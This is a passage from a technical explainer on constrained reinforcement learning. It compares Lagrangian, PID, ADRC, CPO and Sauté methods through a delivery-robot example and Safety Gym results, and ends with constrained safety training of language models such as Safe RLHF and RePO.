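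The result holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $100\epsilon$, so tasks with long horizons need a more accurate network.

### Why the policy oscillates

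A zero gap means the method can find the right weight and reward, but it may still end with the wrong policy. Suppose the robot starts with $\lambda=0$ and a step size of 0.5, and each policy update finds the best route for the current weight.

| Update | $\lambda$ | Best route | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Shortcut | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Long | 0 | 1 |
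| 4 | 1 | Shortcut | 4 | 2 |

From then on, $\lambda$ alternates between 1 and 2, and the robot alternates between Shortcut and Long. Neither route solves the problem on its own, but over each cycle the robot averages a reward of 7 and a cost of 2, the same as the optimal mixture. A smaller step size does not stop the alternation. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ ends up alternating between 1.4 and 1.6, close to the correct 1.5, but the robot still switches between the same two routes. It also takes Shortcut for the first eight updates, instead of the first two, before $\lambda$ is high enough to make it switch.

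*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the zero gap, shows what the alternating updates guarantee for an agent that keeps acting while $\lambda$ keeps changing. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier proof, the agent's long-run average costs meet the limits with probability one, and its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the furthest that a cost can be from its limit. For the robot, $B$ is 2, so with a step size of 0.5 the reward could fall short by at most 1, although the actual shortfall is zero. The guarantee does not cover stopping training at some update and keeping the latest policy.

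Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes $\lambda$ as an input alongside the state, and they keep updating $\lambda$ after training ends. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place that connects them. A deterministic policy without $\lambda$ always leaves the connecting place in the same direction, so it never returns to the other region. With $\lambda$ as an input, the agent can turn towards whichever region it has neglected. The delivery robot would alternate between Shortcut and Long on a predictable schedule. That might satisfy a designer who objects to randomising, although every second run would still have a cost of 4.

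Another response is to change the relative speed of the two updates. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have usually assumed that the policy changes faster than the multiplier. Szepesvári argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the multiplier should change faster. A fast policy reaches the best response to the current $\lambda$, which is almost always a deterministic policy. If the policy moves slowly and $\lambda$ moves fast, $\lambda$ rises above 1.5 as soon as the robot takes Shortcut more than half the time, and this pushes the policy back towards the mixture.

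Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half of the time. With step sizes of $1/k$ for the policy and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the multiplier at update $k$, the policy converged to one half, but slowly and with oscillations. With the step sizes swapped, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between extremes. He had not seen a complete analysis of the approach.

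### Borrowing from control theory

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that keeps the cost at its limit. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It tends to overshoot because the sum stays high after the violation has ended. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its trend:

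$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current violation and $I_k$ is its running sum, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method.

The route example shows how the proportional term helps. Let $p$ be the probability of Shortcut, with Long taking the rest, so that reward is $4+6p$ and cost is $4p$. If the policy follows the slope of its weighted score, $p$ changes at the rate $6-4\lambda$. Under the ordinary update, $\lambda$ changes at a rate of $\alpha(4p-2)$ for some constant $\alpha$. Together these give

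$$\ddot p+16\alpha\,(p-\tfrac12)=0,$$

where the dots denote rates of change over time. This is the equation of a spring without friction, so $p$ swings around one half indefinitely (ignoring the bounds on $p$ and $\lambda$). A proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $16\beta\,\dot p$ to the left-hand side. It acts as friction, and $p$ settles at one half.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, where simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. With the ordinary update, a faster multiplier reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, which supports Szepesvári's view that the multiplier should be the faster-moving variable. But reward fell because $\lambda$ jumped between extremes. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations while keeping reward relatively high over a wide range of multiplier speeds. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

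The correct multiplier also depends on the units of the reward. If the robot's rewards were ten times larger, the correct $\lambda$ would be 15 instead of 1.5, and a controller tuned for the old units would respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, training on a simple navigation task was almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

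PID control still needs tuning for each task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method treats noise and the effects of a changing policy as one unknown disturbance to the cost, estimates it during training, and adjusts $\lambda$ to cancel it. It also starts with a temporary limit equal to the current cost and smoothly tightens it towards the real limit. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduces how often training breaks the limit by up to 74%, the size of the violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. The moving limit contributes much of the gain. In one test with a simulated racing car, the violation rate was 33% with it and 65% without it.

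### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy within the limit during training, including the intermediate ones. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build it on trust-region methods, which improve the policy in steps small enough for predictions from the current policy's data to remain accurate. At each step, CPO solves

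$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\;& J_c(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

The advantage $A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following its current policy there, and $A_c^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The expectations are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. The last line limits the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

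For a large network, CPO approximates this problem. Let $g$ and $b$ be the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, and let $H$ be a matrix that measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy. The approximate problem is to maximise $g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)$ subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k)-d+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

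When both constraints bind, its solution has the form

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\kappa_k}\,H^{-1}\big(g-\lambda_k b\big),$$

where $\kappa_k$ sets the length of the step. (Achiam and colleagues write $\nu$ for the cost weight and $\lambda$ for the trust region's multiplier.) The bracket is the gradient of $J_r-\lambda_k J_c$, so CPO also follows a weighted sum of reward and cost. The Lagrangian method carries its weight over from one update to the next, whereas CPO computes a new one each time from the current gradients and the remaining allowance.

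Suppose the robot starts by always taking Long, mixes only Long and Shortcut, and may change the probability of Shortcut by at most 0.2 per step. The first two steps raise it to 0.2 and 0.4. The weight is zero in both because the limit does not yet restrict the step. The third step stops at 0.5, where the cost reaches the limit of 2, and its weight is 1.5. The robot reaches the correct mixture without breaking the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method began with two rounds of Shortcut.

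In longer tasks, the new policy visits different states from the old one, so the predicted cost can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the trust-region problem satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The robot makes one decision per run, so $\gamma$ can be zero and the bound allows no violation. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound allows a violation of about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. That is too loose to certify most systems, though it does show that dividing $\delta$ by four halves the worst case.

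The approximations can also produce a policy that breaks the limit. If no step within the trust region would bring the predicted cost back to the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

After either kind of step, CPO shortens the step if the sampled estimates violate the constraints. In most of their tests, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by including in the constraint cost the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

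"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tasks. A Lagrangian baseline with the same trust-region steps usually met the limit by the end but went above or below it during training. With this baseline, a four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. With a fixed penalty, the four-legged robot incurred very large costs at a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn reward at a weight of 5.

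### Learning a preference over objectives

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) starts from multi-objective reinforcement learning instead. Its method, LP3 ("learning preferences and policies in parallel"), alternates between improving the policy for the current preference over reward and cost, and changing the preference according to whether the policy meets the limit. If the preference is a pair of weights, $1/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on cost, and $\lambda$ follows the usual update, LP3 is the Lagrangian method. A correct multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to weights of 0.4 on reward and 0.6 on cost.

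This view lets the designer replace the weighted sum. The algorithm can compute an improved version of the current policy for each objective, then fit the new policy to a compromise between these versions, with the preference setting how much each one counts. As a simplified illustration, suppose the version for reward doubles the robot's odds of taking Shortcut over Long, the version for cost halves them, and the new policy averages the two with weight $w$ on the reward version. From an even mixture, the two versions take Shortcut with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With $w=\tfrac12$ these average to 1/2, so the policy stays where it is, and it returns there if disturbed. For any $w$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the probability of Shortcut settles at $3w-1$. The policy moves smoothly along the front as the preference changes, whereas the policy from a weighted sum jumps from one end to the other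 at $\lambda=1.5$.

This is why such a method can find points that weighted sums miss, even though randomised policies make the achievable set convex. Weighted sums leave ties along a straight edge, and the method avoids them. A neural network may also be unable to represent every mixture. For example, a network that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot turn sharply left half of the time and sharply right the other half. The set of results it can achieve may then have dents, and no weighted sum selects a point inside a dent, just as none selects Corridor when the robot cannot randomise.

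LP3 can also learn a range of preferences instead of one. A single network takes the preference as an input and represents a set of policies that meet the limit. This helps a designer who does not yet know the exact limit, and it makes LP3 similar to methods that compute the Pareto front. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues similarly train a policy that takes $\lambda$ as an input, but it maximises weighted sums, so it tends to learn the corners of the front.

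### Results on Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods, one built on proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the other on trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They used 18 Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 25 on the expected cost of each run. The scores below are averages relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on each measure. Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step throughout training.

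| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit and CPO did not, the opposite of the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues, who include Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO on harder tasks. They also left out the term for predicted danger that had given CPO a safety margin, and used three random seeds per task. They cautioned that because they tuned the methods by hand, the results may not show any of them at its best.

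CPO loses this comparison because the benchmark ranks every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. If the benchmark treated reward and cost simply as two objectives, neither kind of method would dominate the other, since CPO earned more than twice the reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of the unconstrained score, so they met the limit mostly by failing to do the task. CPO exceeded the limit there by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

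Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended the benchmark to 54 environments and 16 algorithms. They likewise warn that CPO's approximations can lead to inappropriate updates. Results from 2026 show that better multiplier rules help by very different amounts depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each method broke the limit during training when they added it to several standard algorithms, including two called TRPO and TD3:

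| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, car pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TRPO, racing car reaching goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car reaching goals | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Even the best combination broke the limit in 29% of cases, so none of these methods would be safe to train around people without further protection. ADRC's advantage can persist after training. On a simulated swimmer, with TRPO used in both cases, the trained policy had a violation rate of 12% with ADRC, compared with 38% with PID, and its reward was 36.3 instead of 28.7.

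Oscillation near the limit was still an open problem in November 2026. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trace it partly to the multiplier falling once a policy becomes feasible, so that optimizing for reward pushes the policy back over the limit. When their algorithm predicts that an action will lead to too much cost, it samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. They report far fewer violations on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better reward. The correction applies only during policy updates, so it does not block a dangerous action when the agent takes it, and it depends on a learned cost estimate that may be wrong.

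## Checking that the trained policy meets the requirement

A policy trained with a constrained method can still fail to meet the limit, as happened with CPO on Safety Gym. A policy can also meet the limit on average and still do what the designer wanted to prevent. Checking a policy therefore starts with averages over many runs, then covers individual runs, different starting conditions, and data not used in training.

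### Reward, final cost and cost during training

Ray and colleagues use three measures on Safety Gym, each of which helps detect a different failure. A low reward can reveal that an agent meets its cost limit by barely attempting the task. The cost per run at the end of training shows whether the final policy meets the limit. The cost rate, averaged over every training step, shows how much harm the agent did while learning.

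The cost rate includes all cost, not only the part above the limit, because equal totals usually mean equal risk. With a limit of 25 and runs of 1,000 steps, a rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training run met the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long training period can average out a dangerous start, and that a cost that swings widely can have the same average as a steady one. For example, a delivery robot that alternates between Shortcut and Long has the same cost rate as one that always takes Corridor. A plot of cost against training time shows both problems.

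A designer with several requirements should record each cost separately. Safety Gym gives a cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one signal before applying the limit. A single signal makes algorithms easier to compare, but a policy could meet the combined limit by breaking fewer vases while hitting more moving obstacles.

All of their experiments used the limit of 25, so they do not show how much a stricter limit would have reduced the reward. Training at several limits and plotting reward against measured cost shows this. For the robot, the plot would show the straight front from Long to Shortcut. The plot can also reveal failed training, because raising the limit never lowers the best available reward. If the measured reward drops as the limit rises, the algorithm has probably found a poor policy at the higher limit.

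In Lagrangian methods, another warning sign is a multiplier that keeps growing, which happens when no policy can meet the limit. With Long closed and a limit of 1, for example, a step size of 0.5 raises the robot's multiplier by at least 0.5 at every update. The multiplier also grows for a while when it starts too low, so growth alone does not prove that the limit is impossible. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can train a policy to minimise cost and ignore reward. If even that policy exceeds the limit, this agent probably cannot meet it.

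### Average results and single runs

The robot's even mixture of Long and Shortcut meets the cost limit of 2 on average, but half of its runs have a cost of 4. If every run must have a cost of at most 2, the best policy is Corridor, with a reward of 6 instead of 7.

The two requirements apply the CMDP's scoring rule $f$, which gives $-\infty$ to any result over the limit, at different points. The designer can average the runs and then apply $f$, or apply $f$ to each run and then average the scores. For the even mixture, the results are

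$$f(7,2)=7\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 f(4,0)+\tfrac12 f(10,4)=-\infty.$$

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first approach, which averages returns before scoring them, scalarised expected returns. They call the second, which scores each return before averaging, expected scalarised returns. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, so with $\lambda=1.5$ the mixture scores 4 either way. When the requirement is a limit, the order can change which policy is best.

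Ray and colleagues mention three other constraints that limit something besides the average cost of a run. A chance constraint limits the probability of a high-cost run, a tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, and a stepwise constraint limits the expected cost of the next action in each state. An almost-sure constraint requires a run's cost to stay within a cap with probability one. The table applies each of them to the robot.

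| Constraint | Requirement | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected cost is at most 2 | Half Long, half Shortcut | 7 |
| Stepwise | Expected cost is at most 2 in every state | Half Long, half Shortcut | 7 |
| Chance | At most 10% of runs cost more than 2 | 90% Corridor, 10% Shortcut | 6.4 |
| Tail-risk | The worst 10% of runs cost at most 2 on average | Corridor | 6 |
| Almost-sure | Every run costs at most 2 | Corridor | 6 |

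The stepwise constraint changes nothing here because the robot decides in only one state. In longer tasks, it prevents a policy from offsetting danger in one state with caution in another. The best policy under the chance constraint has an average cost of 2.2, so this constraint is not simply a tighter limit on the average. It limits how often a run's cost exceeds 2, but not by how much.

To respect a cap on a whole run, an agent generally needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining allowance $z$ to the state. Without discounting, as in their experiments, it follows

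$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t).$$

Once $z$ falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at each step in place of its usual reward. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can train the agent. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy's expected loss is still finite, that policy stays within the cap with probability one. In practice they have to use a finite penalty. In a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with outlying costs, but penalties of 10,000 and above brought some of these outliers back, probably for numerical reasons. When they removed $z$ from the state, the agent became too cautious and did the task worse.

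In their Car Goal task, a wheeled robot drives to a goal near a hazard and incurs cost for each step inside the hazard. They set the limit to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was about 20. These are the results per run, taken from training data:

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
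| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Tail-risk Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the first two Lagrangian methods met the limit on average, but about one in ten of their runs had a cost of roughly 50 or more, much the same as with no constraint. PID control lowered the mean cost but still had the highest 99% quantile, because a steadier multiplier still constrains only the average. Sauté did far better with a slightly lower reward, though its mean cost was not zero. If 99% of its runs had zero cost, the remaining 1% must have averaged about 22 or more, which is over the limit.

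No finite number of test runs can confirm that a policy meets an almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues usually test each policy on 100 runs. A policy that breaks its cap in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of showing no violations in such a test. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs.

Comparing several caps also takes less computation with Sauté, because the cap is just the starting value of $z$. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with caps drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested them at 40 and 80. These policies stayed within the caps more reliably than policies trained only for a cap of 60.

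### Starting conditions

A run can have a high cost because of where it starts, even when chance plays no part. The double pendulum moves deterministically, but policies trained with Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average cost by prioritising the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost would therefore rise if more runs began in the positions where the policy prioritises the task.

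Szepesvári's two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how far a policy can miss its limit when the distribution of starting states changes. When 75% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3, so it moves right in a quarter of all runs. The quarter of runs that start on the right exactly offset these moves, which leaves the policy no margin, and any larger share of left starts breaks the limit. If every run starts on the left, the same policy moves right in a third of them with nothing to offset those moves, so it misses its limit by 1/3.

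Measuring the expected cost separately from each starting state catches this failure. The overall cost is a weighted average of these costs,

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_s \mu(s)\,J_c(\pi\mid s_0=s),$$

so the designer can calculate the cost for any mix of starting states without new runs. A policy that meets the limit from every starting state also meets it for every mix, but it may earn less. In Szepesvári's example, such a policy must always stay on the left, which halves the reward at the 75% mix from 0.5 to 0.25.

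Most robots have too many possible starting states to test one by one. Safety Gym draws a new layout for every run and has a sparser and a denser version of each task. Ray and colleagues suggest moving a trained agent from the sparser version to the denser one to study how quickly it adapts to new safety requirements. Measuring the agent's cost in the denser version before it adapts would show how much the original policy depends on the layouts it trained on.

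### New data: the case of language models

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and nobody can list all the prompts users will write. The cost usually comes from a second model, which is trained on human judgements and can be wrong. A test therefore needs new prompts and a judge that was not used in training.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model that gave harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. A Lagrange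 multiplier adjusted the weight on cost relative to reward as the language model trained.

Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). This gives some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separate safety requirements are easier to learn.

Dai and colleagues first state the requirement as a limit on every answer, $C(y,x)\le0$ for each prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limit the average instead, $\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le0$, where $d$ is an adjustable margin. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds, adding prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful before this training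 and 2.45% after it, and helpfulness also improved.

They also compared the method with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier. The comparison shows that a good fixed weight is hard to find, but one might still exist, since they tested none between 2 and 5.

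A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the answer with a cost of 5 is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and trained it further under the average limit. This did not make it safer.

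Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), ignores negative costs and in effect requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big]\le 0.$$

This works like the zero limit that bans certain states, because safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. Training rewards all answers for helpfulness and penalizes only the unsafe ones, with weight $\lambda$.

The same change solves the robot's problem with Corridor. Under a cap of 2, only Shortcut has any excess cost, so its score is $10-2\lambda$, while Long and Corridor keep their 4 and 6. Every weight above 2 now selects Corridor, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot select at any weight. RePO therefore does not need to find one correct multiplier. Its weight rises with each violation up to a preset maximum and never falls, so a growing weight is not the warning sign it is in the Lagrangian method.

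Peng and colleagues measured the share of safe answers in two ways for models that started from Alpaca-7B:

| Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% |
| RePO | 96% | 72% |

RePO leads on both measures, but GPT-4 still judged 28% of its answers unsafe. The cost model used for the first column also supplied the costs for RePO's training. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap between the columns could come from the new prompts, the new judge or both. Whatever the cause, a designer who looked only at the first column would be far too confident that the policy is safe.

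*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input, and keeps its limit on average cost and its multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test on held-out data and releases a model only if it passes, which guards against models that meet the limit only on the training sample. The test still checks expected cost, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones, and its guarantee does not extend to prompts unlike those in the held-out data.

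Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, track Sauté's remaining allowance as a language model generates text. Each new token (a word or part of a word) uses up some of the allowance if it makes the answer less safe. A small learned model steers the choice among possible continuations, and the language model is left unchanged. They prove that an ideal version is safe with probability one. On the test prompts, the practical version gave safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with the final Safe RLHF model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

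Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model, then compares them quantile by quantile. With $Q(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ let the designer emphasise the most harmful answers, and $\kappa$ sets the required improvement. The integral counts only improvements, so a policy with a large gain at some quantiles could still meet the requirement despite a loss at others. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when there are no such losses, and they report that these losses typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

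They tried seven sets of weights on a model with 3 billion parameters. When scored by the cost model, five of the seven gave a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF's 93%, and the best, with weights on the tail alone, reached 97%. They then tested on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version with tail weights was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of the prompts, more harmful on 25%, and tied on the rest. Both shares varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so its advantage on new prompts was too small to be sure of.
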